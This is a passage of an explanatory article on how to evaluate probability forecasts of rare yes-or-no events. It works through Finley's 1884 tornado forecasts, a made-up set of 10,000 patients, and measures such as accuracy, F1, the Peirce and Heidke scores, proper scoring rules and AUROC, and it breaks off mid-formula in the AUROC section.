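# Evaluating forecasts of rare yes-or-no events

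## Basic terms and a worked example

A probability forecast of a yes-or-no event is a number from 0% to 100% that expresses how likely the event is. For example, a forecast might give a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 4% chance that a patient will die in hospital. Evaluating such forecasts means comparing them with what happened. Meteorologists call this forecast verification, and medical statisticians call it validation. The same methods work in both fields and in many others. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) mention solar flares, spam email, credit approval and reoffending by criminal defendants.

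Forecasts of rare events are harder to evaluate. Tornadoes, large earthquakes and uncommon complications of surgery are so rare that forecasting "no event" every time is nearly always correct, but useless. The share of correct forecasts, the measure most people would think of first, is therefore not very informative. Statisticians have proposed many other measures. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses 32 for medical models alone. The ranking of forecasters can depend on which measure is used. In a set of solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compared, the Korean Space Weather Agency did better than Trinity College Dublin on one standard score and worse by an infinite margin on another.

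### From a probability to a yes or no

An event counts as 1 and a non-event as 0. Many events are defined by choosing a cut-off on a continuous quantity. Frost, for example, is a temperature at or below 0°C. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) covers ten clinical datasets. In one of them, low blood sugar is a reading below 70 mg/dL, and 1.85% of the readings were that low. A lower cut-off would have made the event rarer. In teaching material on yes/no forecasts, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (2018) advises picking a cut-off that is meaningful to the forecast's user.

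People often use a probability to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to operate or whether to issue a tornado warning. The threshold is the probability at or above which the user treats a forecast as a "yes" and acts on it. It depends on the consequences of the decision, so users of the same model can reasonably have different thresholds. The ADNEX model, for example, estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A common recommendation is to choose advanced over conservative surgery when that probability is at least 10%. Van Calster and colleagues explain that this means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%.

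With a threshold in place, every case falls into one of four cells. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that a working group of meteorologists maintains, illustrates them with an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "yes" | 82 hits | 38 false alarms | 120 |
| Forecast "no" | 23 misses | 222 correct negatives | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

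Medical writers call hits "true positives", false alarms "false positives", misses "false negatives" and correct negatives "true negatives". Most yes/no measures are ratios of these four counts. The table does not include the forecast probabilities, so at a threshold of 10%, forecasts of 11% and 95% both count as "yes". The table also applies to only one threshold, and changing the threshold produces a different table from the same forecasts.

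### Base rate, discrimination, calibration and proper scores

The base rate is the share of cases in which the event happens, or hits plus misses divided by the total. In the rain example, it is 105 days out of 365, or about 29%. Doctors call it prevalence and meteorologists call it climatology. It does not depend on the forecasts. Across the datasets of Andersen and colleagues, it ranges from 1.85% for low blood sugar to 35% for diabetes in a sample of Pima Indian women.

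Discrimination is how well the forecasts give higher probabilities to events than to non-events. It depends only on the order of the forecasts. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the model's discrimination unchanged, although no woman's probability would then come near the threshold for advanced surgery.

That flaw would show up in calibration, the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in 4% of the cases she gives a 4% probability, in 25% of the cases she gives 25%, and so on for every probability she uses. A forecaster can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. For example, someone who gives the base rate to every case is calibrated but cannot tell any two cases apart.

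A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, and forecasters are ranked by their average score over many cases. Some rules reward forecasters for giving probabilities they don't believe. Suppose a hospital paid its forecaster a bonus for each event that she had put above 50% and charged her nothing for false alarms. She could collect every bonus by forecasting 100% for every patient. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Van Calster and colleagues say that such a measure "cannot be fooled". These definitions concern expected scores, so over a small number of cases a worse forecaster can still get the better score by luck.

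### Ten thousand patients and five forecasters

A made-up example gives these terms something to work on. Of 10,000 patients, 100 have the event, so the base rate is 1%. A risk model, MODEL, sorts the patients into three groups. It gives 9,000 of them a probability of 0.2%, and 18 of these have the event. It gives 800 patients 4%, and 32 have the event. The last 200 get 25%, and 50 have the event. In each group the frequency equals the forecast, so MODEL is calibrated. (In a real sample the counts would scatter around these values. Setting them exactly equal keeps luck out of the comparison.)

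MODEL has four rivals:

| Patients | Events | MODEL | ZERO | BASE RATE | HALVED | REBALANCED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% | 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 16.6% |
| 800 | 32 | 4% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 80.5% |
| 200 | 50 | 25% | 0% | 1% | 12.5% | 97.1% |

ZERO gives every patient a probability of zero. BASE RATE gives every patient the same probability, equal to the overall frequency of the event. HALVED divides each MODEL forecast by two, so it ranks the patients in the same order as MODEL, but its probabilities are all too low.

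REBALANCED copies a common practice in building risk models. When events are rare, people often train the model on equal numbers of events and non-events, either by discarding most of the non-events or by duplicating events. Discarding here would mean keeping all 100 events and one in 99 of the 9,900 non-events. The middle group has 32 events and 768 non-events. About 7.8 of those non-events would remain, so events would make up 80.5% of the group (32 out of 39.8). A model trained on the thinned data would therefore give these patients a risk of 80.5%, though only 4% of them have the event.

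The same result follows from the odds, meaning the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event. Keeping one non-event in 99 multiplies every patient's odds by 99. A forecast of 4% has odds of 1 to 24, or 0.0417. Multiplying by 99 gives 4.125, and converting back to a probability gives 4.125/5.125, which is again 80.5%. Dividing the odds by 99 brings back MODEL's forecasts. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, worked out how the two sets of probabilities are related and proposed a correction for models trained this way.

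Rebalancing can be justified when one kind of error is worse than the other. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a theorem on how to change the proportion of non-events in the training data so that the resulting yes/no decisions reflect how bad each kind of error is. In the example, a 50% threshold on REBALANCED and a 1% threshold on MODEL both select the 1,000 patients in the upper two groups. But the 80.5% is not a patient's actual risk.

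Applying a threshold shows how the five differ. At 10%, MODEL forecasts "yes" only for its top group, giving 50 hits, 150 false alarms, 50 misses and 9,750 correct negatives. HALVED produces the same table, since its 12.5% for that group is still above the threshold. REBALANCED forecasts "yes" for all 10,000 patients, and ZERO and BASE RATE for none. At 4%, MODEL also forecasts "yes" for the middle group, giving 82 hits, 918 false alarms, 18 misses and 8,982 correct negatives. HALVED still forecasts "yes" only for the top group, because its 2% for the middle group is below the threshold.

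### Why one outcome cannot settle the matter

MODEL gives a patient in the middle group a 4% chance of the event, and HALVED gives her 2%. If she does not have the event, as is most likely, the outcome hardly favours either forecast, because both made it very likely. If she does have it, neither forecast was wrong, because both allowed for it. The difference shows only over the whole group. Among 800 such patients, MODEL's figure implies 32 events and HALVED's implies 16, and 32 occur. A single case can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so the first event refutes ZERO.

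Weather forecasters regularly have to explain to the public that a single outcome can't show whether a probability forecast was right. *30% of the time, it rains every time*, a post on the US government site Climate.gov, answers readers who asked whether the seasonal outlooks were any good. The outlook for the winter of 2013–14 gave Texas a 40–50% chance of above-average temperatures, which still left a 20–25% chance of below-average ones. Neither a warm winter nor a cold one would have settled whether that outlook was right. The post recommends checking many years of forecasts together.

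The number of cases an evaluator needs depends on what she wants to distinguish, and it can be very large. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, imagined a forecaster who calls three elections in four correctly and a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead (her 75% chance of being right times the pundit's 50% chance of being wrong), a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being level. It takes 24 elections, or 96 years, for her chance of being ahead to reach 95%. Separating a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 89% from a rival who gives 85% takes 2,588 years. These figures already assume that elections are independent and that skill never changes. Counting each state as a separate test helps less than the number of states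 suggests, because forecasting errors in the same year tend to go in the same direction across states.

Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, disagrees. He argues that various statistical methods make it possible to judge forecasts much sooner, and that forecasts which have survived many election cycles are probably informative. The disagreement is partly about how sure we need to be, since a 95% chance of holding the better record is a demanding standard and weaker evidence can still be useful. But Berry also relies on records over many cycles, so his argument doesn't support judging a forecaster by one election.

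### What to settle before choosing a measure

An evaluator should first decide which cases to test on, because a bad selection can make any later measure misleading. Testing only on cases where the event happened is a tempting mistake, because people remember those cases. Among the 100 patients who had the event, MODEL gave none a probability above 25% and gave 18 of them 0.2%, while REBALANCED gave half of them 97.1%. A review of only these patients would make REBALANCED look much better. Forecasters who expect such a review have a reason to exaggerate. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, shows the same selection effect with supermarket sales. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a sales forecast above zero, so all of these items look overforecast, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Tichy's remedy is to group the cases by forecast and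 then look at the outcomes, as in the table above for MODEL's patients.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster believes), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it helps somebody to decide better). A forecast can have high quality but little value. An example from *Forecast verification* is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is excellent but nearly worthless. According to the same site, forecasters may deliberately overforecast fog at airports, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. With probability forecasts, a cleaner way to get the same protection is to report the honest probability and lower the threshold for acting on it. In medicine, Van Calster and colleagues insist that justifying a model's use on patients requires weighing the harm of each kind of error,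 in addition to showing good discrimination and calibration.

The last step is to choose a reference forecast to beat. Meteorologists use the word skill for the improvement over an undemanding forecast, such as random chance, persistence (tomorrow will be like today) or climatology, because some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others. For the 10,000 patients the natural reference is BASE RATE, though it has an advantage over any real forecast because it uses the event frequency from the same cases it is tested on. Where doctors already have a working method, the base rate is too easy to beat. For example, one of the datasets Andersen and colleagues used covers coronary artery disease, with a base rate of 11.1%. One model for it adds a genetic score to a guideline-recommended score that uses age, sex, chest pain and known risk factors. A hospital deciding whether to pay for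 the genetic test needs to know how much it improves on the guideline score.

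## Why accuracy and other yes/no measures mislead

In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He published his results that July and reported an accuracy above 95%. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the story of the argument that followed, in which Finley's critics invented several of the yes/no measures still in use. Finley's forecasts for the three months add up to this table:

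| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803 (96.6%). In August, someone signing only as "G." pointed out in a letter to *Science* that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could get about 95% by predicting no tornadoes for a whole season. There was no tornado on 2,752 of Finley's 2,803 occasions, so never forecasting one gives an accuracy of 98.2%, which is higher than Finley's.

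Finley did have some skill at forecasting tornadoes, though. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, calculate that he had about 15 times as many hits as expected by chance. His accuracy suffered because he had more false alarms than hits. A "yes" forecast raises expected accuracy only if the event is more likely than not, and even a skilled forecaster of rare events is seldom that sure.

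### Subtracting what chance would give

The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied to Finley in September 1884 by calculating how many hits to expect by chance. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so 100 tornado forecasts scattered at random would get about 1.8 hits (100 × 51/2,803). Gilbert credited the other 26.2 of Finley's 28 hits to skill.

Gilbert first divided the hits by the number of occasions that had a tornado, a tornado forecast or both. Meteorologists now call this measure the threat score or critical success index. Finley's score is 28/123, or 0.228. Gilbert was dissatisfied with the measure because it depends heavily on how common the event is. Treating "no tornado" as the event changes Finley's score from 0.228 to 0.966. Subtracting the hits expected by chance from the top and bottom of the fraction removes this problem. The result is 26.2/121.2, or 0.216, whichever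 outcome counts as the event.

The same correction works for accuracy. A random forecaster with Finley's 2,703 "no tornado" forecasts would get 2,703 × 2,752/2,803 of them right, or 2,653.8. Adding the 1.8 chance hits gives 2,655.6 correct forecasts by chance. Finley had 52.4 more than that, and a perfect record would have had 147.4 more. The ratio of these two numbers is the Heidke skill score:

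Heidke score = (correct forecasts − correct by chance) / (all forecasts − correct by chance)

For Finley's forecasts, the Heidke skill score is 52.4/147.4, or 0.36. The meteorologist Heidke published the score in 1926, but Murphy found that the mathematician M. H. Doolittle had worked it out in 1888. Medical statisticians call it Cohen's kappa.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce took another route. Suppose an infallible forecaster makes a fraction *i* of the forecasts, and someone who knows nothing makes the rest, saying "tornado" with probability *r*. Together they forecast a share *i* + (1 − *i*)*r* of the tornadoes. They also say "tornado" on a share (1 − *i*)*r* of the occasions without one. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves *i*, which Peirce took as the measure of success:

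Peirce score = share of events forecast as "yes" − share of non-events forecast as "yes"

Finley's score is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52. His record looks like that of a forecaster who is infallible 52% of the time and guesses the other 48%. Doctors call 28/51 the sensitivity and 1 − 72/2,752 the specificity. They call the score, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the Youden index.

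Ebert and Milne show how the two scores are related. Both have 52.4 as the numerator, but the Peirce score divides it by the number of extra correct forecasts a perfect forecaster would make compared with chance. A perfect forecaster would have issued 51 tornado forecasts instead of 100. Someone issuing 51 at random would get 2,702.9 forecasts right, 100.1 fewer than a perfect forecaster, and 52.4/100.1 is again 0.52. The Heidke score compares a perfect record with the chance result for 100 tornado forecasts. Ebert and Milne call this incoherent, since nobody who issues 100 tornado forecasts for 51 tornadoes can get them all right. Both scores give zero to a forecaster who always says "no" or always says "yes", and random forecasts get zero on average.

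Some of the people involved doubted that any such score was useful. Doolittle did not claim that the one he had worked out in 1888 had scientific value. He thought Finley's mistake was to average two very different kinds of forecast, and that subtracting chance from such averages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". The climatologist Wladimir Köppen preferred to compare the weather that followed each kind of forecast. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's forecasts of a tornado and 0.9% of his forecasts of no tornado.

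Single numbers are also easy to misread. The odds ratio for Finley's table is about 45, which means the odds of a tornado were about 45 times as high after a tornado forecast (28 hits to 72 false alarms) as after a "no tornado" forecast (23 to 2,680). *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian research centre CAWCR, wrongly explains the ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit and not a false alarm.

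### The five forecasters at a 50% threshold

Much machine-learning software turns probabilities into yes/no forecasts at a threshold of 50% unless the user changes it. MODEL's probabilities never exceed 25%, so at this threshold it forecasts "no" for all 10,000 patients, as do HALVED, ZERO and BASE RATE. All four have no hits, 100 misses and an accuracy of 99%. REBALANCED forecasts "yes" for 1,000 patients, with 82 hits, 918 false alarms and an accuracy of 90.6%. Accuracy therefore ranks ZERO level with MODEL and well above REBALANCED.

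People who work with rare events often replace accuracy with one of three measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. It always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Peirce score, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. It equals twice the number of hits divided by the sum of the number of "yes" forecasts and the number of events. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the yes/no forecasts and the outcomes.

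REBALANCED scores highest on all of these measures. Its balanced accuracy is 86%, against 50% for the other four. Its F1 is 0.15 and its Matthews correlation is 0.24, against 0 for the others on both. But it contains no information that MODEL lacks, and MODEL gets the same scores at a threshold of 1%. REBALANCED scores higher at 50% only because its inflated probabilities exceed that threshold.

MODEL, HALVED and REBALANCED all put the patients in the same order, so any threshold applied to any of them produces one of four lists:

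| "Yes" for | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Peirce (Youden) | F1 | Matthews | Heidke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | **99.0%** | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 200 | 98.0% | 74.2% | 0.48 | **0.33** | **0.34** | **0.32** |
| Top 1,000 | 90.6% | **86.4%** | **0.73** | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| All 10,000 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

(With nobody or everybody on the list, the Matthews correlation is strictly undefined, and by convention people set it to 0.)

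The best list, in bold, depends on the measure. Accuracy is highest when nobody is treated, F1 when 200 patients are treated, and balanced accuracy when 1,000 are treated. An evaluator who picks one of these measures in effect also picks a threshold and decides how many false alarms a hit is worth.

One extra hit raises accuracy by as much as one extra false alarm lowers it, so forecasting "yes" improves expected accuracy only when the event's probability is above 50%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* by assigning a loss of *c* to a false alarm and 1 − *c* to a miss. When *c* is one half, every error has a loss of one half, so accuracy equals one minus twice the average loss. At any other value of *c*, accuracy and average loss can rank forecasters differently. They point out that maximising accuracy in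 criminal sentencing means counting a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release.

Flores and colleagues also used a language model to check how often papers report accuracy, having it read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among the papers with yes/no classifiers, 55.8% reported accuracy at ICML (general machine learning), 61.3% at FAccT (fairness and accountability) and 33.6% at CHIL (health). Fewer than 15% of papers used proper scoring rules. The researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, but in those, the model had correctly identified whether they reported accuracy. The survey doesn't show how many of the papers dealt with rare events, where accuracy misleads most.

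Balanced accuracy has the opposite problem. Among the 10,000 patients, each extra hit adds 1/100 to sensitivity and each extra false alarm subtracts 1/9,900 from specificity. One hit therefore offsets 99 false alarms, so a "yes" raises the expected score whenever the probability is above 1%, the base rate. In any dataset, balanced accuracy implies a threshold at the base rate, whatever the event is and whatever a "yes" leads to.

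F1 has a stranger implied threshold. Adding a group of patients to the "yes" list raises F1 only if the group's event rate is more than half the current F1. With the top 200 on the list, F1 is 0.33, so the next group would need an event rate above 17%, but its rate is 4%. A better model would therefore have a higher implied threshold, and it is hard to think of a decision for which that makes sense. F1 also leaves out correct negatives, so it changes when the evaluator swaps the labels. If "no event" counts as the event, REBALANCED's F1 rises from 0.15 to 0.95. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures, and F1 was the only one that was neither proper nor clearly a measure of statistical performance or of the consequences of decisions.

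Leaving out the correct negatives helps in one situation, when their number is unknown or arbitrary. Finley's count of 2,680, for example, depended on how he divided up the map and the day. Ebert and Milne accept F1 and the threat score when the count is unknown or ill-defined, but they say this is unusual in forecasting rare, severe events.

### How wrong probabilities can score better

Suppose a clinic weighs the harm of each kind of error and sets a treatment threshold of 3%. (A later section covers how to choose a threshold.) This means it accepts up to 32 false alarms for each hit. MODEL gives its middle group 4%, or 24 false alarms per hit, so the clinic should treat these patients. HALVED gives them 2%, so a clinic using it would not treat them. It would miss 32 more events and avoid 768 false alarms, which is a worse result by the clinic's own standard.

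HALVED beats MODEL on most of the measures, even though MODEL's probabilities are exactly right and HALVED's are all wrong. The clinic treats the top 200 patients if it uses HALVED and the top 1,000 if it uses MODEL, so the scores for both can be read from the table above. HALVED has higher accuracy (98.0% against 90.6%), a higher F1 (0.33 against 0.15) and higher Matthews and Heidke scores. A measure is improper if it can give wrong probabilities a better score than the right ones, even with luck taken out.

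Balanced accuracy gives the right answer here, but only because the 3% threshold is close to the base rate. Suppose the clinic's threshold is 10% instead, so that it accepts at most nine false alarms per hit. MODEL then selects the top 200 patients and has a balanced accuracy of 74.2%. A forecaster who tripled all of MODEL's probabilities would give the middle group 12% and so select those patients too. Her balanced accuracy would be 86.4%, though each extra hit would come with 24 false alarms.

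Van Calster and colleagues conclude that all such measures are improper at the thresholds that matter in medicine. They describe a few exceptions at other thresholds. No forecast can beat the true probabilities on accuracy at a 50% threshold, or on balanced accuracy or the Youden index at a threshold equal to the base rate, although wrong probabilities can tie with them. The paper lists F1 at the base rate as another exception, but the example contradicts this. At a 1% threshold, MODEL has an F1 of 0.15. Dividing its probabilities by five lowers the middle group to 0.8%, which takes that group off the list and raises F1 to 0.33.

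The same thing happens with real patients. Van Calster and colleagues tested the ADNEX model on 894 women with ovarian tumours. Its probabilities were too low, and 23% more tumours were malignant than it had forecast. At the 10% threshold, its accuracy was 79%, its F1 was 0.82 and its Matthews correlation was 0.63. When the researchers corrected the probabilities to fit the data better, every strictly proper score improved, as it should, but accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation all got worse. The correction raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. Since 49% of these women had a malignant tumour, these measures can mislead even when the event is common. Rarity makes the problem worse because it usually puts the base rate and the useful thresholds far below 50%.

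According to Murphy, nobody in the argument over Finley seems to have asked how a measure might influence what forecasters choose to forecast. The earliest discussion of this question he mentions is in the 1950 paper that introduced the Brier score.

### When the forecast is only a warning

Properness is a standard for probabilities, but some forecasts don't give any. Finley said only that conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. At Rogers Pass in Canada, where more than 130 avalanche paths threaten a 40 km stretch of the Trans-Canada Highway, someone has to decide whether to close the road. Ebert and Milne, who give this example, think that yes/no forecasts like these need a yes/no measure of skill. They defend the Peirce score as the only one in the literature that meets three requirements.

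Their first requirement, which is hard to dispute, is that the measure give credit only for doing better than chance. This rules out accuracy. It also counts against F1, because a random forecaster's F1 varies between datasets, so the same value can be better than chance on one dataset and worse on another.

Ebert and Milne next require that forecasts be judged by the events, not the reverse. They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the man's list, he has bought the wrong thing, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the list is wrong. Forecasters are in the detective's position, so "I would have had a higher score if there had been more tornadoes" is a poor excuse. Ebert and Milne therefore reject positive predictive value, which starts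 from the "yes" forecasts and measures what share came true, and F1, which includes it.

This is less convincing as a rule for evaluators. Someone who hears a tornado warning wants to know how often the warnings come true. Van Calster and colleagues consider positive predictive value more relevant to doctors than sensitivity, because a doctor has to decide knowing the forecast but not the outcome. Anscombe's distinction is about who has made a mistake when forecast and event disagree, and it doesn't show that the share of warnings that come true is unimportant.

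The remaining requirement is that a miss count for more than a false alarm when the event is severe. For Finley's table, each miss lowers the Peirce score by 1/51 and each false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so a miss counts as much as 54 false alarms. The Heidke score stays the same if the numbers of misses and false alarms change places. Ebert and Milne compare two invented forecasters who each have 5 hits, 500 correct negatives and 6 errors. The one with a single miss has a Peirce score of 0.82 and the one with five misses has 0.50, while the Heidke score is 0.62 for both. (The two can't have been forecasting the same cases, since one faced 6 events and the other 10, but the weights per error make the same point.)

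The figure of 54 depends only on how rare tornadoes were in Finley's data, not on the damage they did. If Finley had divided each district into four and each tornado had struck only one quarter, there would have been the same 51 tornadoes in 11,212 cases, and a miss would have counted as much as 219 false alarms. Ebert and Milne discuss a related "scope problem", in which a smaller forecast area makes the event rarer and leads to more overforecasting. They also admit that the weighting would be a drawback for severe events that are common, because misses would then count for less than false alarms.

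The choice of score can affect how many warnings forecasters issue and how many avalanches they miss, as shown by a 2004 study by Heierli and colleagues that Ebert and Milne discuss. The study's method finds the past days most similar to today and forecasts an avalanche if at least *k* of them had one. The Peirce score is highest at *k* = 2 for the Swiss data and *k* = 3 for the Scottish data. The Heidke score is highest at *k* = 3 and *k* = 5, respectively, which means fewer warnings and more missed avalanches. In the Swiss data, warnings come true at most 30% of the time for any value of *k*, so never forecasting an avalanche would give the highest accuracy.

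Ebert and Milne consider the Peirce score's choice of *k* the most skilful, but a form of the properness objection applies to it too. A forecaster who wants a high Peirce score should issue a warning whenever she thinks the event is more likely than the base rate, which for Finley means above 1.8%. If her agency wants warnings only above 10%, she can improve her score by ignoring that threshold. Ebert and Milne acknowledge that the Peirce score encourages more warnings than the Heidke score does. They regard this as an advantage, and add that how much overforecasting is too much depends on the event and on the public's trust. The Peirce score contains no information about these consequences of issuing warnings.

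So the Peirce score is useful for checking whether a warning service does better than chance, and for comparing services whose users would accept about as many false alarms per hit as the base rate implies. It cannot determine how often to warn. If two forecasters issue the same number of warnings for the same cases, the one with more hits scores better on every measure in the table above, so the choice of measure hardly matters. If they issue different numbers of warnings, it is safest to publish all four counts so that users can weigh the errors themselves.

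### What happens as events get rarer

Tornadoes occurred in about one in 55 of Finley's cases. Another problem appears with much rarer events, because many yes/no scores shrink towards zero however good the forecasts are. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, warn that this makes skilful forecasts of extreme events look impossible.

Their example uses 6,266 UK Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They defined the event as rain above a threshold, which they raised step by step to make the event rarer. At a threshold of about 5 mm, the event happens in 10% of the periods. They adjusted the forecasts so that "yes" forecasts were as frequent as events at every threshold. For comparison, they used persistence, which forecasts the same rainfall as in the previous six hours.

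When "yes" forecasts and events are equally frequent, the Peirce and Heidke scores are identical, and for rare events both are almost equal to the sensitivity. Sensitivity falls as the event becomes more extreme. A forecaster who may issue only six warnings for the six wettest periods has to distinguish those six from other wet periods, and small errors in the forecast amount are enough to miss them. Accuracy rises towards 100% as the event becomes more extreme, for both random and good forecasts.

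The scores of good and bad forecasts both head for zero, but at different speeds. With random forecasts, making the event ten times rarer cuts the sensitivity to a tenth. In the Eskdalemuir data it fell to about a third for persistence and to about three fifths for the Met Office. The extreme dependency score measures this speed:

Extreme dependency score = 2 × ln(events / all cases) / ln(hits / all cases) − 1

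If the base rate is *p*, random forecasts that are "yes" as often as the event occurs will have hits in a share *p*² of all cases. They score 0 because the logarithm of *p*² is twice the logarithm of *p*. Perfect forecasts have hits in a share *p* of cases and score 1. At Eskdalemuir, the score settled near 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for persistence as the event became rarer. The Met Office's advantage was therefore still easy to see at rainfall amounts where both Peirce scores had become small.

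A serious weakness of the formula is that it includes hits and misses but not false alarms. At a 10% threshold, REBALANCED gets a perfect 1 because it forecasts "yes" for everyone and so has no misses. Stephenson and colleagues recognise the problem and advise reporting the score together with the ratio of "yes" forecasts to events. They fixed that ratio at one in their rainfall example, but many real warning systems, including those for tornadoes, issue far more warnings than there are events. The score is useful for checking whether forecasts remain skilful for extreme events, provided the number of warnings is controlled.

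*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) examines how the threshold shifts as events get rarer when an evaluator chooses it to maximise a yes/no measure. Nikolopoulos simulated events with base rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. At the lowest rate, a sample had 20 events and 20 million non-events. The distributions of the model's scores for events and for non-events did not change with the base rate. With a moderately good model, the threshold that maximised F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.99 as events got rarer, and the one that maximised the Matthews correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.99. An institution that used either measure to set its threshold would issue almost no warnings.

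He proposes measures whose best threshold doesn't drift in this way. The main one is sensitivity divided by α × (1 − specificity) + (1 − α), where the institution sets α between 0 and 1 according to how much it wants to avoid false alarms. A higher α should mean a higher threshold and fewer warnings. The paper's text has this backwards, but in its simulations with the moderately good model, the average threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.39 as α goes from 0.1 to 0.5. In the paper's theory, the best thresholds for balanced accuracy and the Youden index are also stable, though neither measure lets the institution adjust the weight on each error. In the simulations, those thresholds still varied a good deal, perhaps because there were so few events.

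Whether the drift is a fault depends on how much harm a miss does. If a model keeps giving the same scores while the event becomes rarer, a score of 0.55 corresponds to a smaller and smaller real risk. Someone for whom misses and false alarms are as harmful as before should then raise the threshold. Nikolopoulos concedes this but replies that in fields such as bank supervision and reliability engineering, the harm from missing an event grows roughly in proportion to the event's rarity.

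His test on consumer loans shows how strong that assumption is. In the original test data, 6.64% of borrowers defaulted. He discarded defaulters until 42 remained alongside 42,014 borrowers who had repaid, a base rate of 0.1%, and left the model's forecasts unchanged. His measures gave cut-offs between 4% and 9%, which remained stable as he thinned the data. But after the thinning, a borrower with a forecast of 9% has a real risk of about 0.14%. If the cut-off stays at 9%, false alarms per hit rise from about 10 to about 700 for borrowers at the cut-off. A bank regulator might accept that many false alarms to catch a default that could bring down other banks. An ordinary lender would lose about as much on each missed default as before, so it would have good reason to raise the cut-off.

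## Measuring how well forecasts rank cases

Accuracy, F1 and the Peirce score all require the evaluator to pick a threshold first. Two popular measures avoid this by covering every threshold. Both measure discrimination but not calibration.

### Two curves and the areas under them

Lowering the threshold adds cases to the "yes" list, starting with those that have the highest forecasts. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity at each threshold against the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-events forecast as "yes" (one minus the specificity). The precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value (precision) against sensitivity (recall).

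MODEL has only three different forecasts, so each curve has three points:

| Threshold | Patients on the list | Events | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 200 | 50 | 50% | 1.5% | 25% |
| 4% | 1,000 | 82 | 82% | 9.3% | 8.2% |
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ordering and averages 0.5 for a random one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half, so counting pairs gives MODEL's AUROC. The 100 events and 9,900 non-events form 990,000 pairs. Each of the 50 events in the top group outranks the 9,750 non-events in the lower two groups, which gives 487,500 correctly ordered pairs. Each of the 32 events in the middle group outranks the 8,982 non-events in the bottom group, which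 adds 287,424. Another 193,752 pairs are ties within a group and count as 96,876. The total is 871,800 out of 990,000, an AUROC of 0.88.

HALVED and REBALANCED have the same AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. ZERO and BASE RATE score 0.5, because every pair is a tie. AUROC therefore separates the three forecasters that can tell patients apart from the two that can't, but it doesn't show that only MODEL's probabilities are right.

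Most software approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, by the average precision, which is the positive predictive value at the point where each event joins the list, averaged over all the events. For MODEL, that value is 25% for 50 events, 8.2% for 32 and 1% for 18, so the average precision is 0.15. Random ordering would give about 0.01, the base rate. HALVED and REBALANCED again get the same score as MODEL.

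### The case against AUROC

A hospital that calls in every patient to whom MODEL gives at least 2% ends up with the list of 1,000 in the table above. An AUROC of 0.88 may sound too good for a list on which 92% of the patients are false alarms. The false-positive rate at this threshold is only 9.3%, but it is 9.3% of a very large number of non-events. The positive predictive value follows from the point on the ROC curve and the base rate:

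Positive predictive value = sensitivity / (sensitivity + false-positive rate × non-events per event)

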